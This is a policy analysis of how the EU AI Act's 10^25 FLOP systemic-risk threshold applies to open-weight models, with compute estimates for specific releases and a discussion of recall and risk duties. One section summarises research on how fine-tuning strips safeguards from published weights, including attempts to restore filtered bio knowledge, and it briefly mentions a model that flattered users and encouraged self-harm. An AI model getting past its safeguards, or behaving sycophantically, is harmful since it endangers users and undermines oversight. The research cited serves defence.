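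Designation would also require the provider to assess and mitigate the risks of later versions from the same pre-training run before publishing them, since they count as the same model. A successor with a new pre-training run would start outside the upper tier unless its own compute or capabilities put it there. If it was also capable but trained with little compute, the Commission would have to begin a new designation, and would need to learn about the model before its release to avoid acting late again.

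## Which open-weight releases plausibly cross the line

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, both from mid-2024, exceed 10^25 FLOP, based on figures their developers published. Mistral Large 2 and xAI's Grok 2 probably exceed it too. Among the 2026 releases, Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the most likely to exceed the threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is so close that whether it does depends on how its later training is counted. Most other strong open models with enough published detail for an estimate are well below the threshold.

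These are estimates from public information, and only the providers' own records could confirm them. Epoch AI's database of more than 3,700 models labels its records by precision. "Confident" records should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, "Likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" ones within a factor of 30. Those ranges are all far wider than the 30% margin the Commission expects from providers.

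### Over the line on published figures

Llama 3.1 405B is the easiest case. It is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

**6 × (405×10^9) × (15.6×10^12) ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP**

Meta's own paper gives the same total, according to *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI's database. The table also lists 16,384 H100 chips. At 40% of the peak speed the Commission assumes, they would take about 68 days to reach that total, which is plausible for a run of this size. Even the bottom of Epoch AI's "Confident" band, a third of the estimate, is 1.3×10^25 FLOP, above the 10^25 threshold.

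Nemotron-4 340B is also dense. Nvidia trained it on 8 trillion tokens and then another trillion, so its training compute was 6 × (340×10^9) × (9×10^12), or about 1.8×10^25 FLOP. It is unclear whether the last trillion tokens were new data or a second pass over old data, but the estimate is the same either way.

| Model and release | Licence | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Source and confidence | Must comply |
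|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 23 July 2024 | Restricted | 405B, all active | 15.6T | 3.8×10^25 | *Compute-intensive models*: Confident | By August 2027 |
| Nemotron-4 340B, 14 June 2024 | Permissive | 340B, all active | 9T | 1.8×10^25 | *Compute-intensive models*: Confident | By August 2027 |

Llama 3.1 would not have qualified for the open-source exemption at any size, because Meta restricts acceptable uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence. Nvidia's licence permits use, modification and distribution, including commercially, so Nemotron-4 340B is the clearest example of an open model that loses the exemption because of its training compute.

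Both companies could try to rebut the presumption, and they would have good evidence. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page ranks the model joint 169th of 248 on its general capability index, the ECI, down from second of 67 at release. The model will be three years old by the August 2027 deadline, and it would be hard to accuse its provider of using benchmark results to disguise a frontier model.

### How Epoch AI estimates compute from performance

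Many developers disclose too little for either of the Commission's formulas. For language models, Epoch AI then works backwards from benchmark results:

1. It collects the model's scores on tests such as MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science), along with the scores of models whose compute it knows.
2. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating training compute to performance. It uses only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because newer models get more out of each operation.
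3. It reads off the compute that corresponds to the model's score on each benchmark, and takes the median.

Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out each model with known compute in turn and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times too high. Some of the errors would have changed a model's legal status. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9×10^24 FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5×10^25.

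One would expect these overestimates for unusually efficient models, because the curve links high scores to large training runs. Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because that extra computation also raises their scores. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so the method is of little use for 2026 releases.

### Over the line on outside estimates

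Mistral did not publish the number of training tokens for Mistral Large 2. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1×10^25 FLOP, based on the company's chips, the likely increase over its previous model, and the model's MMLU score. A simpler calculation also suggests that the model crossed the line. All 123 billion of its parameters are active, so it would cross the line if Mistral trained it on more than 13.6 trillion tokens. Meta used 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1, which came out a day earlier.

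The evidence on Grok 2's training compute comes mostly from xAI's comparisons with other models. xAI said that Grok 2 took more compute than GPT-4 and that Grok 3 took around 15 times as much as Grok 2. Epoch AI estimates Grok 3 at 4.6×10^26 FLOP from its cluster size and training time, which would put Grok 2 at about 3.1×10^25 FLOP. The comparison with GPT-4 is less informative because Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2×10^24 to 4.4×10^25 FLOP.

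Kimi K3 is more important than either, because it was near the frontier when Moonshot released it. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that it ranked third in tests by the evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a Substack analysis, gives the same parameter counts but does not give the number of training tokens.

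A model with that many active parameters crosses the line after about 16 trillion tokens of pre-training. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens in 2025, then trained it on roughly 15 trillion more to produce Kimi K2.5.

| Assumed training tokens for Kimi K3 | Comparison | Pre-training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | Same as Kimi K2 | 9.7×10^24 |
| 30.5 trillion | Same as K2 and K2.5 together | 1.9×10^25 |
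| 33 trillion | Same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.1×10^25 |

K3 falls below the line only under the lowest assumption, and then by 3% before counting any reinforcement learning. That assumption is the least likely. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argued that open developers had neglected bigger models and more data, and presented K3 as an attempt to catch up on both.

| Model and release | Licence | Parameters (active) | Tokens | Training FLOP | Source and confidence | Must comply |
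|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2, 24 July 2024 | Non-commercial | 123B (all) | Undisclosed | 2.1×10^25 | *Compute-intensive models*: Likely | By August 2027 |
| Grok 2, August 2024; weights August 2025 | Restricted | – | Undisclosed | 3.0×10^25 | *Compute-intensive models*: Confident | By August 2027 |
| Kimi K3, weights 27 July 2026 | Probably restricted | 2.8T (104B) | – | About 1 to 2×10^25 | Calculation from size: moderate | From release |

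*A dash marks a missing detail. "From release" applies to models first placed on the EU market since 2 August 2025.*

None of the three licences looks likely to pass the open-source test. Mistral allows free use of Large 2 only for research and other non-commercial purposes. xAI bars people from using Grok 2 to train other companies' general-purpose models. Moonshot lets developers download K3, adapt it and build products on it, but requires at least some companies that sell access to the model to sign a commercial agreement, which is enough to lose the exemption.

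Grok 2's deadline also depends on its release history. *Compute-intensive models* lists it as available only through xAI's own service, which was true until xAI published the weights in August 2025, three weeks after the cut-off for the longer deadline. But users of the social network X had been able to use the model since 2024. A model enters the market only once, so Grok 2 should still get the longer deadline.

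Moonshot has no such extra time. It published K3's weights six days before enforcement began. If it expected the model to cross the threshold, it should have notified the Commission before or during training.

### How many models are over, and how many are open

Epoch AI's list of models over 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries from 12 developers. It appears to date from mid-2025, and a current count would be higher. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, all of which would also exceed the EU's 10^25 line.

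The list does not mark which models are open, but at least four of the 33 have downloadable weights: Llama 3.1 405B, Nemotron-4 340B, Mistral Large 2 and Grok 2. Another entry, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training when Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 5.2×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI also found 22 models that it believed were under the line but could not confidently rule out.

It counts separate training runs, so fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B are not counted, and DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek trained from it, count as one. The Commission takes a similar approach when the same provider makes all the versions. An outside company that modified Llama 3.1 405B would become a provider in its own right only if the modification used about 1.3×10^25 FLOP, a third of the original compute.

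### DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 3% short

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models. The larger one, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

**6 × (49×10^9) × (33×10^12) ≈ 9.7×10^24 FLOP**

Training on about another trillion tokens would close the gap, and DeepSeek did train the model further. It is hard to say how much of that work counts, because DeepSeek spread it across several models. It first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, each on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate all the specialists.

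The last step is distillation, and the Commission's counting rules exclude the compute used to train the parent model. Read literally, they mean DeepSeek could leave out all the compute it used on the specialists. It would count only the compute for pre-training and the final step, including the compute for any private training text the model generated.

The opposite reading, that the specialists' compute counts, is at least as reasonable. The exclusion makes most sense for an independent parent model, such as another company's. DeepSeek made its specialists to improve V4-Pro, and the Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. For the earlier V3.2, DeepSeek reported that later training used more than a tenth as much compute as pre-training. The same share would bring V4-Pro to about 1.07×10^25 FLOP.

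The Commission could settle the question by stating whether a specialist trained from the same base model counts as a parent.

If V4-Pro is over the threshold, DeepSeek could start its case for rebuttal with its own report, which puts the model about 3 to 6 months behind the leading closed models in reasoning.

### Capable models that fall well under

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were among the strongest open models when they came out, and neither is close to the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Training a dense model of the same size on the same data would have taken 6.0×10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

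Kimi K2 is larger than V3 but took slightly less compute to train. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which works out to about 3.0×10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI puts the May 2025 version of R1, which is V3 with further training, at 4.0×10^24 FLOP, and that total would still have to more than double to reach the line.

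| Model and release | Licence | Parameters (active) | Tokens | Training FLOP | Source and confidence | Must comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 | – | 1.6T (49B) | 33T | 9.7×10^24 before later training | Calculation from *DeepSeek-V4*: high for pre-training | From release |
| GLM-5, February 2026 | Unrestricted | 744B (40B) | 28.5T | 6.8×10^24 | Calculation from Z.ai's figures: high for pre-training | From release |
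| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Unrestricted | 1T (32B) | About 30.5T | 5.8×10^24 | Epoch AI: Likely | Unclear |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Unrestricted | 117B (5B) | Undisclosed | 4.9×10^24 | Epoch AI: Confident | From release |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 version | Unrestricted | 235B (22B) | 36T | 4.8×10^24 | Epoch AI: Likely | By August 2027 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, September 2026 | – | 552B (16B) | 45T | 4.3×10^24 | Calculation from DeepSeek's figures: high for pre-training | From release |
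| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Use limits at first, later MIT | 671B (37B) | 14.8T | 3.3×10^24 | Calculation from DeepSeek's figures: high for pre-training | By August 2027 |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Large services must credit it | 1T (32B) | 15.5T | 3.0×10^24 | Calculation from *Kimi K2*: high for pre-training | By August 2027 |

*"Unrestricted" is Epoch AI's own category. It does not settle whether a licence meets the Act's conditions. For models under the line, the last column refers to the duties of the lower tier.*

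It is unclear whether Kimi K2.5 has until 2027 to comply, because Moonshot built it on K2, which was already on the market in July 2025. A fine-tuned version of K2 would keep the 2027 deadline. But *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes further pre-training on about as much data as the first run, which looks more like a second large run than an update. Whether K2.5 counts as an update or a new model doesn't change its total compute.

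DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is the most awkward model in the table for a rule that relies on compute. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the base model is about as good as V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, and 5% to 10% better on tests DeepSeek had held back. Its pre-training took less than half as much compute as V4-Pro's. The model activates 8 billion parameters when reading a prompt and 16 billion when writing. The right figure for the formula is 16 billion, because each token passes through the whole network in training.

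DeepSeek also claims that the finished model matches closed frontier models on the vast majority of benchmarks, but admits that it lags on agent tasks that need expert scientific knowledge. If independent tests confirm the company's own results, V4.1-Flash would be a real example of a strong model trained with little compute, which only a designation can reliably bring into the upper tier. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) covers an updated version from October, and any compute DeepSeek used for that update counts toward the same total.

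Older models show the same mismatch in reverse. The ECI scores below come from slightly different dates, but the differences between them are too large for that to explain.

| Model | Training FLOP | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 128 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9×10^24 | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2×10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8×10^24 | 148 |

Llama 3.1 405B, the only model in this comparison that the law presumes to have high-impact capabilities, has the lowest score, although it took at least six times as much compute as any of the others. Later models benefit from better data, much more reinforcement learning, and more training data per active parameter. Epoch AI found that this ratio had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 in open-weight language models. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 39 tokens per active parameter, and V4.1-Flash on about 2,800.

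### Recent releases that are hard to estimate

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls it the world's largest open-source model by parameter count, but size alone does not determine how much compute a model took to train. The name suggests that Moonshot developed it from K3. If so, K3's compute counts towards its total, and K3.1 Pro is probably over the line too.

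Alibaba's Qwen3.8 is a similar case. In July 2026 the company previewed it and promised to release the weights of the full 2.4-trillion-parameter model. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3, the model would cross the line with more than 46 billion active parameters, or 1.9% of the total. V4-Pro activates about 3% of its parameters and Kimi K3 nearly 4%, so Qwen3.8 is more likely than not to cross the line.

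Its smaller predecessor, Qwen3.5, has 397 billion parameters and activates 17 billion. It would need to be trained on 98 trillion tokens to cross the line, far more than any of the models above.

GLM-5 is the best evidence of how close models from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) are to the line. It was trained with 6.8×10^24 FLOP and would have needed nearly 50% more to reach the line. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. If it made them by training GLM-5 further, they may be closer, but it isn't possible to tell from a version number how much training went into a model.

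Mistral released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The model has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. Mistral disclosed that it used 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, but did not disclose the number of training tokens. The model would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to cross the line. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 in the Commission's example, so 3,000 of them at 50% utilisation would have taken about 78 days to reach the line. A large developer could manage both figures, so the model belongs in the unknown group. Its status matters more than that of Large 2 because its licence could qualify for the exemption.

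Nvidia's recent open models activate far fewer parameters than Nemotron-4. Nemotron 3 Nano, from December 2025, activates about 3.5 billion, and training it on 25 trillion tokens took roughly 5×10^23 FLOP. Nvidia also announced a much larger model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with up to 50 billion active parameters. It would cross the line if trained on about 33 trillion tokens, the amount DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

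Meta and OpenAI have kept their strongest recent models closed. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta published in April 2025, took only about 2.2×10^24 FLOP to train, and Meta offered its 2026 model Muse Spark only as a service. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for OpenAI's closed GPT-5 is 6.6×10^25 FLOP, 13 times its figure for gpt-oss-120b, which came out the same week. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes OpenAI and Google as publishing open-weight families while reserving their most capable systems for services they control.

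Alibaba also used to follow this pattern. It offered Qwen3-Max, which Epoch AI estimates took 1.5×10^25 FLOP to train, only as a service. If Alibaba releases the weights of Qwen3.8 as promised, the open models over the line will increasingly be Chinese.

### Where the providers stand

Among the providers of these models, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole Code of Practice in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

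Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The refusal does not reduce Meta's duties for Llama 3.1 405B.

None of the Chinese developers discussed here was on the Commission's first list of signatories, which it published in August 2025, a year before Kimi K3.

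A signature does not show whether a company has notified the Commission about a particular model. Small firms with no model near the threshold have also signed, and the Act does not require providers to announce their notifications.

The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August 2026, under the title "Simple request for information". Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, discusses them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, an article for a privacy professionals' association. He says they show that the Office expects providers to have already checked whether their models pose systemic risk, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative.

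Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, so the Office must have had a provisional view of which recipients were in that group, either from notifications or from its own research. There were more than 30 recipients, well over twice the number of developers on Epoch AI's 2025 list, so many of them probably have no model over the line.

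The names of most recipients of the Commission's requests are not public. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It reports that the Commission confirmed the requests on 29 August and said they had gone to providers in different regions, without releasing a full list. The article advises Chinese developers to build compliance into training before regulators require it, but does not identify any Chinese recipients.

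DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba or Z.ai may have been among the recipients of the AI Office's requests. A request to DeepSeek could settle whether V4-Pro counts as a model with systemic risk, since the AI Office can ask for compute records that outsiders lack. According to Huxiu, a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine.

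## Whether one threshold suits both published weights and closed services

The same compute threshold applies to models with published weights and to closed services. The AI Office can ask every provider of a large model the same questions, but a provider that has published the weights has far fewer options for acting on the answers than one that runs a closed service.

### What makes a release irreversible

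Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because the provider can't afterwards stop people from using, copying or modifying the model. Closed deployment is reversible as long as nobody steals the weights.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it offers only as a service. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

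| Action after launch | Closed service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | Works for all users at once | Reaches only the provider's own pages and hosts that cooperate |
| Fix a flaw | Every user gets the corrected version | Users can keep the old version |
| Filter requests and answers | Possible | Anyone running a copy can switch the filters off |
| Monitor use | Possible through accounts and logs | Only through public sources and reports from others |
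| Ban a user | Possible | Impossible for anyone who has a copy |

The licence makes little difference here. A provider can sue a company that breaks a restrictive licence, but it can't retrieve the copies and often won't know who has them. The model's size matters more, because few people own the hardware to run a model with trillions of parameters. A provider that persuades the main hosting companies to drop such a model will cut off most of its users, though anyone with a saved copy and enough chips can still run it.

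A closed service can cause irreversible harm too, since nobody can take back instructions that a chatbot has already given to a criminal. But the provider can keep the next criminal from getting them. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), states that after a model's weights are published there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies".

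### Safeguards that have to survive publication

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can undo this training. A provider that plans to publish the weights therefore needs safeguards that still work after others have modified the model.

The most promising candidate so far is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons:

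1. They searched their training documents for a list of terms connected with biological threats. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in.
2. A strict filter removed all the others, which made up 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used a small AI classifier to take a second look at the flagged documents in the final phase, and removed only about half of them, or 5% of all documents in that phase.
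3. They trained several models from scratch, with and without filtering. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and saw 550 billion tokens.
4. They tested the models on questions about biology that serve as a harmless stand-in for truly dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess. They also used a second format in which the model doesn't see the four options together.
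5. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

In the second format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no measurable loss of general abilities and took less than 1% of the training compute. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much hostile training as models with safeguards added at the end.

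The many people who adapt open models with no bad intentions can also disable a safeguard by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues trained some of the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a leading safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. The filtered models showed no more knowledge of such material than before.

These results come from small models. By the Commission's formula, each took about 2.3×10^22 FLOP to train, roughly 1/440 of the systemic-risk threshold. Nobody knows whether a model a thousand times larger would infer the missing knowledge from the remaining data. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance in a scientific paper, and none of the defences withstood a combination of attacks. O'Brien and colleagues consider 10,000 steps modest, because an attacker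 equipped for a hundred steps can easily run thousands. They think good training data may be the real obstacle, since the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering also doesn't suit every danger. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that it works better against specialised scientific knowledge than against general tendencies such as toxic language. They add that one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. Hacking is especially hard to filter for, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

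Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems in five areas: filtering, training methods that make safeguards harder to remove, tests of modified models, gradual release, and ways to trace models after release. Researchers who develop such training methods often report that their safeguards withstand thousands of examples of hostile training, but when other researchers test them, even the best fail after several hundred steps.

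The testing gap matters most for the law. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate models with state-of-the-art methods. For an open release, that should include testing what the model can do after someone has tried to remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running such a test before release. They also found no standard procedure for it. The AI Office can require providers to run these tests, but it will have trouble comparing the results.

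### The charge that the trigger is too lenient

Suppose a flaw in a model causes harm at a steady rate, and somebody discovers it three months after launch. The provider of a closed service can end the harm then. If the weights are public, the harm continues until defences catch up or attackers move on to something better. If that happens two years after launch, the total harm is eight times as great, even though the models are identical. On this argument, the law should impose duties on open models at a lower level of capability than on closed ones.

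Casper and colleagues provide the technical premises for this argument. They treat tampering and uncontrolled spread as the defining difficulties of open-weight models. One co-author, Yoshua Bengio, also helped draft the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. But they leave governance out of their paper and don't propose a separate threshold.

The EU AI Act's threshold applies regardless of how a model is released, but Recital 110 lists "release and distribution strategies" and "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk. A provider above the threshold that plans to publish its model's weights should therefore find more risk to address under Article 55 than one that keeps the same model on its own servers. Both have the same duties, but the first may have to do much more to fulfil them.

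The criticism is much stronger for models below the threshold, where the Act requires less of open providers than of closed ones. If two models are each trained with 9×10^24 FLOP, the provider of the closed model has to keep technical documentation, while the provider of the open one can qualify for the exemption. Neither has to test for systemic risk. The European Commission (2024) acknowledged in a set of questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, that some models behind the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for example through their reach or the software built around them. The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but usually only after people have downloaded it.

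Timing is also a weakness for models above the threshold. Recital 112 of the EU AI Act calls early notice "especially important" for models that a developer plans to release openly. But the European Commission specifically asks only for the compute estimate and how the provider arrived at it. Its guidelines don't mention release plans, so the AI Office could receive a notification before training starts and still not know that the weights will be public.

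Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories also give the Office a Model Report, which describes the model, the results of its risk assessment and the reasons for releasing it. The report would normally reveal the plan, but it is due only by the day the model goes on the market. If the Office believes that a provider is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 more business days for the full one. This delay is reasonable for a service, which the provider can still change if the Office finds a problem, but for published weights the full report may arrive too late to reconsider the release.

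### The charge that the duties do not fit open developers

The opposite complaint is that developers who publish weights cannot meet Article 55's duties, because those duties were designed for a company with servers, customer accounts and a way to shut the model off. EleutherAI and its co-signatories made a similar complaint in 2023 about the Parliament's Article 28b, though they did not oppose stricter duties above a threshold.

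Whether the complaint holds for the present law depends largely on what the AI Office accepts as compliance. The best guide to this is the Code's safety chapter, and its drafters clearly considered open releases.

| Subject | What signatories have to do | What this means for published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Consider the release strategy and how easily others can remove safeguards | Publication counts as a possible source of risk |
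| Safety measures | Make them robust, for example against hostile fine-tuning, given the release strategy | Filters that users can switch off count for little |
| Security | Protect the weights from theft | The commitment ends when the weights become public |
| Monitoring | Gather information about the model's abilities and effects | Feedback, bug bounties and public forums can replace usage logs |
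| Incidents | Report what they know by fixed deadlines | The clock starts when the provider learns of its model's involvement |

An open developer can meet the Code's monitoring and reporting requirements. Most of the monitoring methods the Code lists as examples work without access to users' conversations. Signatories have to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15, but an open developer isn't late if it could not have known about the incident. The final report should include an analysis of the cause and the inputs involved. A developer without logs often won't have this information, but signatories only have to provide it to the best of their knowledge.

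Some of the rules favour publication. Signatories have to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and one accepted way is to make the weights downloadable. They must also provide the version with the fewest safeguards. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one downloadable model. This makes sense, because a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free. Each new leading open release can therefore relieve competitors of the commitment to protect their weaker models from theft.

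A fairer complaint is that the original provider is held responsible for what strangers do to its model. An outsider who modifies a model becomes a provider only after using more than about a third of the original training compute. Removing safeguards takes far less. The longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues used about one token for every 1,800 in the models' original training. Someone who strips a model's safeguards will therefore almost never have duties under Article 55, so the original provider's risk assessment is the only one that covers the modified model.

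That burden is real but not unreasonable. The original provider has to consider that people will tamper with its model, which is easy to foresee, but it doesn't have to predict every modified version. The European Commission set the cutoff at a third partly because it thinks the original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications would change the risk.

Open developers also have fewer ways to make a dangerous model acceptable. Signatories may proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". A company might meet this test for a service with strict account checks but fail it for the same model released as weights. It could then sell access to the model but not publish it. This unequal result is hard to call discrimination because it follows from the difference in risk, but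 it amounts to a ban for a developer whose whole purpose is to publish.

The Code softens the effect of a single threshold by letting signatories define what level of risk is acceptable, as long as they justify it. This helps open developers but is a concern for everyone else, because a mistaken judgement about published weights can't be corrected.

This work falls to few companies. The European Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models. Small and medium-sized signatories can put less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help with monitoring.

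The greater problem is that most of the rules that distinguish published weights from services are in the Code, which is voluntary, and neither Meta nor the Chinese developers of the largest recent open models were among its first signatories. They still have to comply with Article 55, but its text doesn't mention release strategy, and a provider outside the Code can argue with the Office about how much recital 110 requires.

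### What a recall order can reach

If a provider releases a dangerous model anyway, the Commission can turn to the EU AI Act's *Article 93*. It can request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, the duties for all general-purpose models;
- measures to reduce risk, if the Commission's own evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk;
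- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

"Request" is a mild word for this power, because Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission fine a provider that doesn't comply.

It's less clear what recalling a model means, because Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines recall and withdrawal only for AI systems, the finished products. Withdrawal is any measure "aiming to prevent" a system from being made available further down the supply chain. Recall is any measure aiming to have the system returned, taken out of service or disabled after businesses have received it.

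If the Commission applies these definitions to models by analogy, the word "aiming" means that a provider would have to try to recall its model but would not have to succeed. It could comply by deleting its official download page, asking other hosts to do the same, ending its own service and telling known business users to stop using the model. Such an order would still help, because most companies would rather not build on a model that the EU has recalled, and large repositories would probably cooperate. But it would do very little about people who already have a copy and want to misuse it.

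Article 93 also applies only to the provider, so it gives the Commission no power over someone else who keeps a copy on a private server, or over modified versions under other names. If a company has built the weights into a product, the authorities may be able to act against it under the Act's separate rules for AI systems.

Procedure also takes time. Article 94 of the EU AI Act gives providers the same procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general regulation on market surveillance. That regulation allows at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases. At the download rate that Casper and colleagues give for gpt-oss-120b, people would download a model about 1.4 million times in two weeks.

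Article 93 is more useful before the weights are public. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding. A provider could, for example, commit to keeping the weights private until the model has passed certain tests. If the model is already on the market as a service, the Commission could plausibly use its power to restrict the model's availability to order the provider not to publish the weights. It's less clear whether that power covers a model that isn't on the market yet.

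### The same model, first as a service and then as weights

Suppose a company trains a model with 2×10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold, and launches it as a service in March 2027. In March 2028 it publishes the weights without further training.

A provider places a model on the market only once, when it *first* makes the model available in the EU. The European Commission would treat the service and the weights as one model because they come from the same pre-training run. Publishing the weights in 2028 is therefore probably a further way of making the same model available, rather than a new placing on the market.

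Under the Act's definition, only the first supply of a model counts as placing it on the market. The Commission's guidelines include the example of a model "uploaded for the first time to a public catalogue, hub, or repository", which, taken alone, would cover the upload in 2028. But the Commission adds that readers should interpret its examples in line with the Act's definition.

The date could be earlier than March 2027, because the Commission also counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others. After an internal OpenAI model played a leading part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, Andrš (2026) concluded in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act.

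The company therefore doesn't have to notify the Commission again. More worryingly, it might think that it has also finished its main safety tests. The EU AI Act's *Recital 114* calls for model evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", which in this case was a year before the company published the weights, the only step that nobody can reverse.

Two other rules close most of this gap. The European Commission expects providers to assess risk throughout a model's life, and more thoroughly "before key decisions in the lifecycle". It doesn't list those decisions, but the phrase would mean little if it didn't cover publishing the weights.

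If the company has signed the Code, it has more specific commitments:

1. Its Model Report from 2027 has to state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. If those reasons included filters and account monitoring, publication is such a condition.
2. It has to update the report when the model's use or its "affordances" change materially. Affordances cover what a model's setting allows it to do, and the Code lists release strategy alongside them as a source of risk.
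3. When a provider deliberately changes a model and makes the change available, it has to complete the update and a full risk assessment first.
4. It may go on making the model available only if it judges the risks acceptable.

Under the third commitment, the company could argue that it has not changed the model, since the weights are identical, and so has to update the report only within a reasonable time. But the fourth commitment also covers making the model available, so it would be odd if the company could publish first and judge the risk afterwards. The Code's signatories also agree to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The better reading is therefore that the Code requires a full assessment before publication, though it would be clearer if it said so explicitly.

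The company doesn't have to start again from nothing, because the Code lets it reuse work that is still appropriate.

| Part of the assessment | What the company has from its year as a service | What it needs before publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Test results from 2027 | New tests if methods have improved or the model can use new tools |
| Filters and account checks | Evidence of how well they worked | Other safeguards, since copies will run without these |
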